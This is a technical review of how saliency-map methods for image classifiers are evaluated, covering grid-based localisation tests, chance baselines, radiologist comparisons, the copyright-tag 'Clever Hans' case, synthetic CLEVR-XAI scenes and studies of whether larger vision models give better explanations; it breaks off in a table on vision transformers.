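Lᵢ = Σ_{p in cell i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{p in grid} A⁺(p)

where A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over an n×n grid scores 1/n², which is 0.25 here.

The researchers drew the photographs at random from those the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They made 2,000 maps per method in each setting and tested two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The filter is meant to ensure that each photograph contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. It also excludes photographs that were harder for the network to classify, so the scores come from easy cases.

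In the GridPG ("grid pointing game") setting, the network processes the whole grid as a single image and produces one score per class, so any of the four photographs can affect the goldfish score. This matters when two photographs look alike. In one of the paper's examples, the grid contains dogs of two breeds, and the dog at the bottom right contributes to the score for the breed at the top left. A map that highlights both dogs loses points, although it may describe the network correctly.

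DiFull removes this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The other photographs then can't influence the goldfish score, so any attribution they receive is an error by the saliency method. To make errors more likely, the researchers put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell.

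The methods ranked quite differently in the two settings. On GridPG, gradient methods applied to the input image did badly, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the target cell as inside it. On DiFull, they were almost perfect. Grad-CAM did well on GridPG but worse on DiFull, where it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over all positions, so a feature map that responds to goldfish gets the same weight in every cell, including one that has no connection to the output.

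A near-perfect DiFull score is weak evidence that an attribution method is good. The gradient is zero wherever the input has no connection to the output, so gradient methods would pass even if the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation also passes, although its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. In the extended study *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

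Some of Grad-CAM's advantage on GridPG comes from researchers usually applying it at the last convolutional layer. Tracing the output back to that layer is much easier than tracing it all the way to the pixels, as gradient methods normally do. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and the method that multiplies the gradient by its input at the same late layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

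Blurring the maps also had a surprisingly large effect. On VGG11, integrated gradients maps of the input image outperformed Grad-CAM once the researchers had smoothed them with a wide Gaussian filter. Only the processing of the finished maps had changed. Much of the improvement is due to the scoring formula, which ignores negative values and so treats a noisy region of alternating positive and negative values as if it contained only the positive ones. Blurring the map first lets the two cancel out. For gradient times input, blurring did not work on ResNet-18, which contains normalisation layers that VGG11 lacks.

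The extended study covered seven networks and added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored best overall. However, its score depended heavily on a parameter that sets how much extra weight positive contributions receive. LRP localised poorly at the input when this parameter was low and well when it was high, probably because a method that suppresses negative contributions suits a score that counts only positive ones. Rao and colleagues also show that rewriting a network, without changing its outputs, can make LRP give high attribution to pixels that have no influence on the result, a problem the ranking alone does not reveal.

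### From the best maps to the worst

An average score doesn't show what the failures look like, so Rao and colleagues introduced AggAtt, short for "aggregate attribution". They take all of a method's maps for one grid position (the top left), sort them from highest localisation score to lowest, and divide them into six bins: the top 2%, the next 3%, then 45%, 45%, 3% and the bottom 2%. Then they average the maps in each bin pixel by pixel and print the six averages in a row.

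Averaging the maps works because the target is always in the same place. In ordinary photographs, objects are in different positions, so the average would be blurred. The end bins are narrow because most methods behaved consistently in the middle of the range and differed mainly at the extremes. Next to the averages, the researchers print one individual map from each bin, always the one at the median position.

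The top and bottom bins each hold 40 of the 2,000 maps, and every method the researchers examined on GridPG did poorly in the bottom bin. RISE covers the photograph with random masks and records how the class score changes. On DiFull, it localised well for only about half of the images and produced noise for the rest.

The maps in the worst bins were also the hardest to interpret. On GridPG, the low-scoring maps from Grad-CAM and gradient times input at the last layer often highlighted parts of other photographs that resembled the target class. Rao and colleagues concede that the network may have used those parts. They sorted the maps by localisation, not faithfulness, so the bottom bin may contain some maps that accurately show what the network used.

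Another limitation of AggAtt is that its two central bins each cover 45% of the maps, so their averages can look tidy even if the individual maps vary. Rao and colleagues say that the procedure "eliminates any inadvertent biases from the choice of examples". This is true of the choice of maps to display, but the confidence filter removed the difficult photographs before the maps were sorted.

### The score of a random map

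In the grid, a map that ignores the network should score about 0.25 on every image. In ordinary photographs, the chance score varies with the size of the object. Suppose an image has N pixels, of which M lie inside the object's mask, and a researcher looks at the K pixels that the map ranks highest. If the map is random, each pixel has the same probability K/N of being among them. The mask then contains M·K/N of the top-ranked pixels on average, and their expected share is

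(M·K/N) / K = M/N

So the chance score is the share of the image that the mask covers. This is also true when the score is the share of total attribution, as in the grid formula, because each pixel in a random map receives on average 1/N of the total.

The smallest boxes that pass the 30% filter used by Im and colleagues cover 9% of the image, so the chance score is at least 0.09 in any test that uses the filtered boxes. For a box that spans 60% of the image's width and height, the chance score is 0.36.

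A filter for large objects raises the score of real methods too. Take an invented method that places a share q of its attribution on the object and scatters the rest evenly over the whole image. With a chance score of c, it gets

s = q + (1 − q)·c

If q is 0.30, the score is 0.31 for objects that cover 2% of the image, 0.36 for those that cover 9%, and 0.55 for those that cover 36%, even though the method is equally good in all three cases. A researcher can recover q by calculating (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c is the fraction of the image that the object covers. The result is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. Without this correction, scores from two studies with different object sizes are barely comparable.

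*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) measured the share of each saliency map that fell inside the object's mask in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have traced the objects. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average was 30.5% over all objects and 11.9% over objects that covered less than a tenth of the image. The study compared six methods on four networks, and all 24 combinations scored less than half as high on the small objects as on all objects. Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored only 4.7% on the small objects with ResNet-50, which may or may not be better than a random map, depending on the average size of those objects.

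A map that always marks the centre of the image is a tougher baseline than a random map. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the centre map will beat the random one without using the network. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) mention this problem in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, where they criticise the pointing game, an older test that counts a hit if the map's brightest pixel lies on the object.

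The pointing game also ignores everything in the map except its brightest pixel. Raatikainen and Rahtu show two maps that both count as hits, one with 61.6% of its attribution on a zebra and the other with only 14.7% on a person. A map with 64.6% on a horse counts as a miss because its brightest pixel lies just outside the mask.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Objects in medical images are often small and irregular, and a doctor may act on what a saliency map highlights. The most thorough comparison of saliency maps with expert outlines uses 668 chest X-rays of 500 patients from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and their outlines served as the correct positions. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings. Their agreement with the first two is a more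 informative benchmark for the maps than a perfect score, because experts disagree about where many of these findings end.

The researchers tested seven saliency methods. They turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a brightness threshold, then scored the outline by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. They also recorded a hit rate, as in the pointing game.

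Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% below. Results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was more than twice theirs.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that saliency maps will highlight the right place. Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a pacemaker or tube, and one without, the network scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases, and the overlap between the map and the device (IoU) was 0.163.

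Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. A radiologist who reviewed the maps noticed that they often covered too large an area and merged separate patches into one. Low resolution is a likely cause. Each map starts as a 14×14 grid of values, which the software stretches over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each value covers a square about 140 pixels across, wider than many tubes.

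Chance probably accounts for part of the size effect. If a finding covers a share p of the image, a random selection of pixels with the same area has an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for a finding that covers 1% of the X-ray and 0.11 for one that covers 20%. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also wider for small findings, and the radiologists worked on the same images.

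The main comparison includes only X-rays on which the finding was present and the saliency method produced an outline. The researchers restricted it this way so that the maps wouldn't lose points for the network's classification errors, but the restriction also excludes the cases in which a doctor would most need a warning. Very few images remained for some findings, such as collapsed lungs, which appeared in only about a dozen.

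The researchers interpret low scores cautiously, because a low score could come from a good network with a bad saliency method, a bad network with a good method, or a bad network with a bad method. In the first case, a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of a faulty map. In the second, the map works as intended but still gets a low localisation score.

### The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

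The best-known example of a bad classifier with a good saliency map comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years in an annual competition. Roughly one fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright notice in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for many years.

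Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied a Fisher vector classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). This older type of classifier summarises an image's local patterns in a long list of numbers. On a picture of a horse with a copyright tag, the LRP map marked the tag as the most important feature. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the tag into an image without a horse, and the classifier labelled the image "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

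This map would have had a localisation score close to zero, because nearly all of its attribution lay outside the horse. An edge detector that traced the horse would have scored well. AggAtt would have put the map in its bottom bin, and anyone who treated that bin as a list of method failures would have missed the discovery.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the maps for a whole class, much as AggAtt does. For the Fisher vector classifier, attribution for "horse" accumulated along the bottom of the image and in the lower left corner, where the tag is. For a deep neural network trained on the same task, it accumulated around the centre, where the horses usually are. The tag survives averaging in ordinary photographs because it always appears in the same place, and an unusual object whose position varied would not have shown up in the average.

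*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* repeated the experiment with another kind of network, which learned to separate PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet photographs. Its maps again highlighted the watermarks, as well as the bars that horses were jumping over and the fences around them. A fence is a less obvious artefact than a copyright tag, because many people would accept it as a reasonable clue. The explanation method only has to show that the network uses the fence, whether or not it should.

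A saliency map can also highlight the object without reflecting what the network learned. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and measured how well saliency maps overlapped with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the affected areas. They then randomised the networks' weights. Grad-CAM's overlap dropped sharply, but for several other methods, including the plain gradient, it hardly changed. For those methods, the overlap was therefore no evidence of faithfulness. They may have been responding to the visible structure of the chest regardless of what the network had learned, or their overlap may have been little better than chance before randomisation, leaving it little room to drop.

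A localisation score measures how well a saliency map agrees with an annotator's marking of the object. It measures faithfulness only if the network relied on that object, and a researcher needs separate evidence that it did. In the horse example, Lapuschkin and colleagues got that evidence by removing the tag.

The photograph grids solve part of the problem. A copyright tag or a fence is in the same cell as the horse, so a map that highlights it scores 1. A map that accurately shows a network's reliance on the background therefore no longer loses points, provided that the relevant background is in the target's own photograph. But the score doesn't distinguish a map that highlights the horse from one that highlights the tag, and a saliency method that picked an arbitrary spot within the correct cell would also score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

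### Scenes whose background contains no clues

Researchers can say more precisely what the network uses if they generate the images themselves. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes with three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The surface is the same in every scene, so it can't help the network answer. For simple questions about a single object, the software that draws the scene also produces an exact mask of that object.

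The benchmark includes 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored only the maps for correct answers, using two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution inside the mask. If the mask contains K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie inside it.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Same, large targets only | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
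|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column counts attribution on any object, whether or not the question was about it. Integrated gradients placed 97% of its attribution on objects and Grad-CAM only 32%, so most of Grad-CAM's attribution fell on a surface with no information. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy averaged 0.17 but was very uneven across questions. The median was 0.01, so on half of the questions almost none of its top-ranked pixels were on the target.

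Every method had higher mass accuracy when targets were limited to those with at least 1,000 pixels. The plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82. Chance can't account for most of that rise, because an object of 1,000 pixels covers only 6% of these small images. The researchers attribute the rise to easier questions, since the 1,000-pixel minimum removes small objects and some that other objects partly hide.

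These results contradict the weight randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far removed from real predictions. Guided backpropagation seems to respond to the question here, although this doesn't cancel its failure in the randomisation test. It put 0.58 of its attribution on the target and 0.72 on all objects, so about four fifths of the attribution on objects was on the right one. An edge detector could not achieve this in a scene with several objects.

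Grad-CAM's poor result is probably due more to the type of network. Many image classifiers average each feature map over the whole image before assigning a class, so Grad-CAM loses little when it averages the gradient over positions. The network in CLEVR-XAI compares pairs of positions, and the averaging dilutes information about which ones mattered. DiFull causes the same kind of failure. Grad-CAM can therefore be the best method on chest X-rays and the worst on CLEVR-XAI without either benchmark being wrong.

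The scores also depend on choices the researchers made after seeing the results. For each method, they tried several variants and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 with the usual black image as its starting point. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend. Arras and colleagues disclose all this and treated every method the same way, but someone who uses a method on a new task has no masks to tune it with. Samek, one of the three authors, also co-invented LRP, which ranked first.

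This scoring assumes that the network relied on the target object to answer the question. The researchers tested the assumption with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. For questions about shape, the network could have used the object's shadow, which lies outside the mask. The scores of the best methods hardly changed on the colour questions, which supports the assumption.

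Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also controlled the rule that the network learned. Their images are black squares of 64×64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label is "yes" whenever the large box is present. One of the complex rules requires both boxes for a "yes". Under another, the label depends on the large box if the small one is present, and on the letter otherwise. After training, the researchers tested the network on new images with every relevant combination of objects and confirmed that it had learned the rule.

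A map counted as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference image, succeeded for every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even though the rule stayed the same.

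Under the five complex rules, every method's average score fell. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached the threshold, while Grad-CAM fell further. Each method's worst-case score, which is its score on the combination of objects it handled worst, dropped sharply. With a single exception, no method succeeded on all combinations under any complex rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, tended to highlight every object in the image, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network was following.

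The threshold of one half is sometimes too generous. The large box has 100 pixels and the small one 16, so in an image with only these boxes, a map that highlights all white pixels equally puts 86% of its attribution on the large box. It passes the simple rule although it contains no information about the network. It also beats the chance score for the large box, which is only 2.4% because most of the image is black, so beating chance would prove nothing here. The edge detector that Kim and colleagues include among their baselines is a more suitable control.

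Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The worst-case scores fell again, and every method scored far below the threshold even under the simple rules. They therefore regard the results on the black images as a rough upper limit on the methods' performance on real photographs.

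## Do larger vision models give better explanations?

Large image classifiers often make better predictions than small ones, and many people assume that their explanations are better too. Deeper networks are supposed to learn features closer to human concepts, so their saliency maps should follow a cat or a diseased lung more closely. An author with enough candidate photographs could choose three in which the large network's map is neat and the small network's is scattered, or three that show the opposite.

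*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), by Mateusz Cedro and Marcin Chlebus, tests this explanation-quality trend, meaning a claim that explanations get better or worse as something else changes, on randomly drawn images. The study compares 11 networks from three families:

- ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and between 11.2 and 42.5 million parameters (adjustable weights).
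- DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers, and between 6.9 and 18.1 million parameters.
- Two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, with 85.5 and 302.8 million parameters. Transformers of this kind cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

Seven of the eleven networks learned from scratch. The other four were pretrained: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from CheXpert, and both transformers on 14 million photographs.

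The images came from three collections with masks: 4,369 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs, and 12,047 chest X-rays from a dataset for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Cedro and Chlebus trained every network three times on each collection, with different random seeds, and drew 200 test images at random for each seed. They explained the predictions with five methods, which gave 600 maps for each combination of network, method and collection. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and Feature Permutation. GradientSHAP is similar to integrated gradients but uses random starting images and added noise. Feature Permutation swaps a patch of 16×16 pixels between images and measures how much the network's performance changes.

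### Two ways to score a map

Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA) is the rank accuracy that Arras and colleagues introduced for their computer-generated scenes. If the mask M contains K pixels and P is the set of the K pixels that the map ranks highest, then

RRA = |P ∩ M| / K

Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) is new. It rewards a map for placing positive attribution (evidence for the class) inside the mask and negative attribution (evidence against it) outside:

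DPP = ½ · (positive attribution inside M / all positive attribution + negative attribution outside M / all negative attribution)

DPP counts negative attribution by its absolute value. In an invented example, an image has ten pixels, three of them in the mask. The map gives the pixels in the mask +4, +1 and −1, and the others +3, +2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −2. Only one of the three highest values (4, 3 and 2) lies in the mask, so RRA is 1/3. Half of the positive attribution (5 of 10) lies inside the mask and three quarters of the negative attribution (3 of 4) lies outside, so DPP is (0.50 + 0.75)/2, or 0.625.

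DPP has a weakness that is easier to see in another form. If q₊ and q₋ are the shares of positive and negative attribution inside the mask, then

DPP = ½ + ½ · (q₊ − q₋)

A map therefore scores 0.5 whenever its positive and negative values are spread over the image in the same way, wherever they are. A random map scores 0.5 on average, but so does a map that puts all its values on the diseased area, with positive and negative evenly mixed. In the study, the average DPP of the three gradient methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP) was between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network and collection. Cedro and Chlebus interpret 0.5 as the level of random attribution and concede that DPP hardly separates these maps. Gradients often alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, so the scores may show only that the signs were mixed, not that the maps missed the object.

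### 42 significant differences in 90 tests

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether the networks within each family differed, with a separate test for each collection, method and score. Three families, three collections, five methods and two scores make 90 tests. If size made no difference, we would still expect about 4.5 of them to give p < .05 by chance.

Under fairly mild conditions, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction keeps the expected share of false positives among significant results to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a threshold of 0.05·k/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all smaller ones. Suppose five tests give .004, .015, .028, .041 and .30. The thresholds are .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05, so the first three results count as significant. Four would count without a correction, and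 only one would under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with .01.

After this correction, 42 of the 90 tests showed a significant difference and 48 (53%) did not. The largest network in its family came first outright in 11 of the 42, or 26%. According to the paper's discussion, the largest models score highest in only 12% of comparisons "when significant differences are observed", but 12% is 11 out of all 90 tests.

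Of the 42 significant tests, 19 compared four ResNets, 13 compared three DenseNets and 10 compared two transformers. If every network in a test were equally likely to come first, the largest would do so in about 14 tests, or 33% (19/4 + 13/3 + 10/2, this report's calculation). It actually came first in 26%, and tied for first in at least four more tests. The result therefore fits the idea that size makes no consistent difference, and it is poor evidence that larger networks give *worse* explanations.

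Six of the 11 wins were differences of a few thousandths between DPP scores close to 0.5, all with gradient methods. On the COVID X-rays, for example, ViT-L/16 beat ViT-B/16 by 0.498 to 0.495 with integrated gradients. The other five wins came from Grad-CAM, and four of those came from two sets of maps that each won on both scores.

On the COVID X-rays, the average RRA for Grad-CAM rose from 0.221 for DenseNet-121 to 0.285 for DenseNet-169 and 0.323 for DenseNet-201, the strongest effect of size among the ResNets and DenseNets. An author who used only DenseNets, Grad-CAM and these X-rays could report a clear improvement with size without picking any images by hand. Another author could report that explanations get worse with size by using ResNets and integrated gradients on the pneumothorax X-rays, where the two smaller networks scored 0.029 and 0.030 and the two larger ones 0.020 and 0.023.

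Most of the significant differences were so small that individual images could favor either network. When Cedro and Chlebus compared the transformers' gradient maps of COVID X-rays by RRA, the smaller network scored higher, with an effect size (Cliff's δ) of 0.08. Leaving ties aside, a random map from the smaller network scores higher than a random map from the larger one about 54% of the time. Someone who wanted to show that the larger network gives better maps could find plenty of examples.

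The tests also treat the 600 maps from each network as independent, although they come from only three training runs. Choosing the images at random doesn't fix this. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM score of 0.221 had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, not much less than the gap between its score and DenseNet-169's. A real difference between the trained copies can therefore disappear when the networks are trained again. For the ResNets and DenseNets, the study used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which can detect that some network differs from the others but ignores how the networks rank by size.

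### How well would random maps have done?

A random map's expected RRA equals the share of the image that the mask covers (derived in the previous section). On average, the masks covered 18.1% of the image for the COVID X-rays, 29.7% for the pets and 1.4% for the pneumothorax X-rays.

For maps with both positive and negative values, chance DPP is 0.5. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so the negative half of the score is zero and the maximum is 0.5. If such a map scatters positive attribution at random, some of it still falls inside the mask, so the expected DPP is half the mask share, rather than the baseline of 0 that Cedro and Chlebus give. This report's author calculated the chance scores in the table. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest average among the 11 networks.

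| Collection | Chance RRA | RRA, all five methods | Chance DPP, positive-only maps | DPP, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 | 0.091 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 | 0.149 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

The new baseline changes the Grad-CAM results considerably. Cedro and Chlebus describe Grad-CAM's DPP on the pets as clearly above the baseline of 0. Doubling each score gives the share of the map that fell on the animal. For ViT-B/16, this share was 31.0%, against 29.7% for a random map. The mask shares vary so much between photographs that the average for 600 random ones could easily differ from 29.7% by a percentage point, so the difference may be due to chance. The pretrained ResNet-50 did much better, with 45.0%. On the pneumothorax X-rays, the shares were between 1.4% and 2.0%,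 against 1.4% for a random map.

Correcting for chance also changes the order of the collections. Cedro and Chlebus chose the pets for their randomisation tests as the most favourable case, because the pets had the highest raw scores. ResNet-18's average RRA over the five methods was 0.342 on the pets and 0.268 on the COVID X-rays. The pets scored higher only because they fill more of the frame, which raises the score expected by chance. After the correction from the previous section, (s − c)/(1 − c), the figures are 0.06 for the pets and 0.11 for the X-rays, so the model's maps did better on the X-rays.

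The baseline is the same for every network on a given collection, so it can't change which network ranked first. But it does affect how to interpret a null result. If most maps barely beat random ones, a study can find no trend with network size simply because the methods did poorly everywhere.

For the pneumothorax X-rays, even the baseline is uncertain, because only 2,669 of the 12,047 images have a mask and the paper does not state how it scored the rest. (The 1.4% must be an average over images with masks, because counting the others as zero would have made the standard deviation much larger than the reported 1.6 points.) If the study used only images with masks, its scores are close to chance. If it counted the others as zero, chance RRA would be about 0.003, and even the weakest result would be about three times that.

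### Accurate networks with near-zero scores

The networks classified the same pneumothorax X-rays fairly well, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.87. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the annotated region, perhaps an artefact of how the X-rays were taken.

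That is possible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. The average mask covers 709 pixels. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM starts from a 7×7 grid for images of this size, so each value covers 1,024 pixels, and even a perfect map would spill over the edge of an average mask. The gradient methods don't have this problem, but noise in their maps could hide a network's reliance on the right area. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by covering the annotated region and measuring how far the network's score falls, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the copyright tag from the horse pictures.

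The gap is similar for the COVID X-rays. Every network had an AUC of at least 0.98, yet integrated gradients never scored above 0.235 on RRA, where chance is 0.181. The X-rays come from various sources, so a network might partly have learned to recognise the source. Arras and colleagues used artificial scenes to keep such clues out of the background, but the problem returns when their score is used on X-rays.

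### The role of pretraining

Cedro and Chlebus ran another 60 tests to compare pretrained networks with copies trained from scratch. Thirty were significant after correction, and the pretrained network came first in 15 of those. This even split combines two very different comparisons.

The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored higher in eight of its 12 significant tests, including all four on the pets. Its pretraining included over a million everyday photographs, so better maps of cats and dogs are plausible. The DenseNet-121 pretrained on CheXpert scored higher in seven of its 18 significant tests. However, it never met the convergence criterion on the COVID X-rays or the pets, and the paper advises against using those results as primary evidence. On the pneumothorax X-rays, where its training did converge, it scored lower in all four significant tests, despite its pretraining on chest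 X-rays.

The weight randomisation test seemed to show a clearer benefit. Cedro and Chlebus replaced the weights in ten random layers and subtracted the absolute correlation between the old and new maps from 1, so a higher score means a larger change. The five methods scored between 0.59 and 0.86 on the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and between 0.90 and 1.00 on the pretrained copy. They conclude that pretraining makes explanations depend more on what the network has learned. The pretrained network's maps did change more, but noisy maps also score high on this test, so it can't establish that the maps became more faithful.

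### How far the result reaches

*Beyond the Black Box* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024) had already compared four ResNets on the COVID X-rays. Cedro and Chlebus expected at the time that larger networks would give worse explanations, but 11 of 12 tests showed no significant difference. The larger networks were also no more accurate, with ResNet-18 at 98.4% and ResNet-101 at 95.9%.

The 2026 study also doesn't settle whether explanations improve when a larger network has learned something that a smaller one couldn't. Apart from the CheXpert network, every network had an AUC of at least 0.98 on both the COVID X-rays and the pets, so larger networks could hardly predict better than smaller ones. The COVID networks learned from only about 3,000 images. All three tasks had just two classes and used greyscale images, and only the two transformers had more than 43 million parameters.

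This study measures quality by agreement with a mask, and some of the masks don't mark disease. In the 2024 study, 2,913 of the 4,369 COVID X-rays showed infected patients, and the masks for healthy patients covered the whole lungs. The 2026 study lists 3,812 masks for the same number of images. If the patients are the same, at least 899 masks belong to healthy people. On those images, a high score means only that the map fell on the lungs. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that doctors may use information outside the masks and that tests with radiologists are still needed.

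### A test of nine models with people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also found no benefit from size, but they measured how well people can predict what excites a single unit. They used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people use reference images to pick which of two photographs excites the unit more.

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. For each model, the researchers chose 84 units, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty people judged each unit. The team collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people and kept the 76,000 that passed its quality checks.

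With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and most differences between models were not significant. The study was designed to detect gaps of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Unlike the networks that Cedro and Chlebus trained, these models varied widely in ImageNet accuracy, from about 60% to 85%. Accuracy had no visible relationship with people's scores when the references were photographs, but with synthetic references, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose.

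Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the newest models may even be harder to interpret than older ones. That is less certain, partly because they took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each module, but took units from many kinds of layer in most of the other convolutional networks. Any difference from GoogLeNet could therefore be due to the type of unit rather than the age of the model.

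Units within a single model differed far more than the averages of the nine models did. An author who picked three units from each model could make almost any model look like the easiest to understand. Drawing 84 units at random prevents this, as drawing 200 images at random does for saliency maps.

The 80% accuracy also depends on showing people extreme photographs. The researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme ones for two of the models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and one trained on captioned images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the strongly exciting photograph came from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and with synthetic references it fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers didn't run this harder test on the other seven models, so they would have missed any benefit of size on more ordinary photographs.

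## Vision transformers whose maps point at the background

Tests like those of Cedro and Chlebus give a saliency map a low score when it misses the annotated object. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines a kind of map that often misses the object systematically. For 30 of the 51 vision transformers in the paper's main comparison, this map scores the background higher than the object on more than two thirds of images, and for most of those 30 models it does so on more than 90%.

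### How patch decoding works

A vision transformer turns each patch of a photograph, often 16×16 pixels, into a token, which is a list of numbers. It also adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others. After the last layer, the classification head computes a score for each class from the class token.

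Patch decoding applies the same head to the patch tokens. If the photograph shows an elephant, the researcher takes each patch's "elephant" score and arranges the scores in a grid, which gives a saliency map without computing gradients. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the researcher measures the cosine similarity between each patch token and the model's encoding of a sentence such as "a photo of an elephant".

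In an image of an elephant, most people expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest for "elephant". The technique that produces these scores applies the model's classification head to each patch. It comes from language models, where the output layer normally processes every token. In most vision transformers, the head is trained only on the class token, so its scores for patches may measure something other than the presence of an elephant, or may be meaningless.

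To test the expectation, Schaffer and colleagues compared two averages for each image. If M is the set of patches on the object and Sⱼ is the score of patch j for the correct class, then

S_obj = average of Sⱼ over the patches in M

S_bg = average of Sⱼ over all other patches

A patch belongs to M if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's mask. The fraction A summarises a whole set of images:

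A = (number of images with S_obj > S_bg) / (number of images)

Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. Random noise maps would give an A of about 50% regardless of object size, so A doesn't need the correction for object size that localisation scores do. An A near zero is far from random, because anyone who knew the model was inverted could reverse its maps and find the object almost every time.

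### Accurate models with inverted maps

The researchers calculated A over all of PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet photographs with object masks, so they could not pick favourable images.

| Model | A | Label | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | Aligned | 91.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | Unexplainable | 92.6% |
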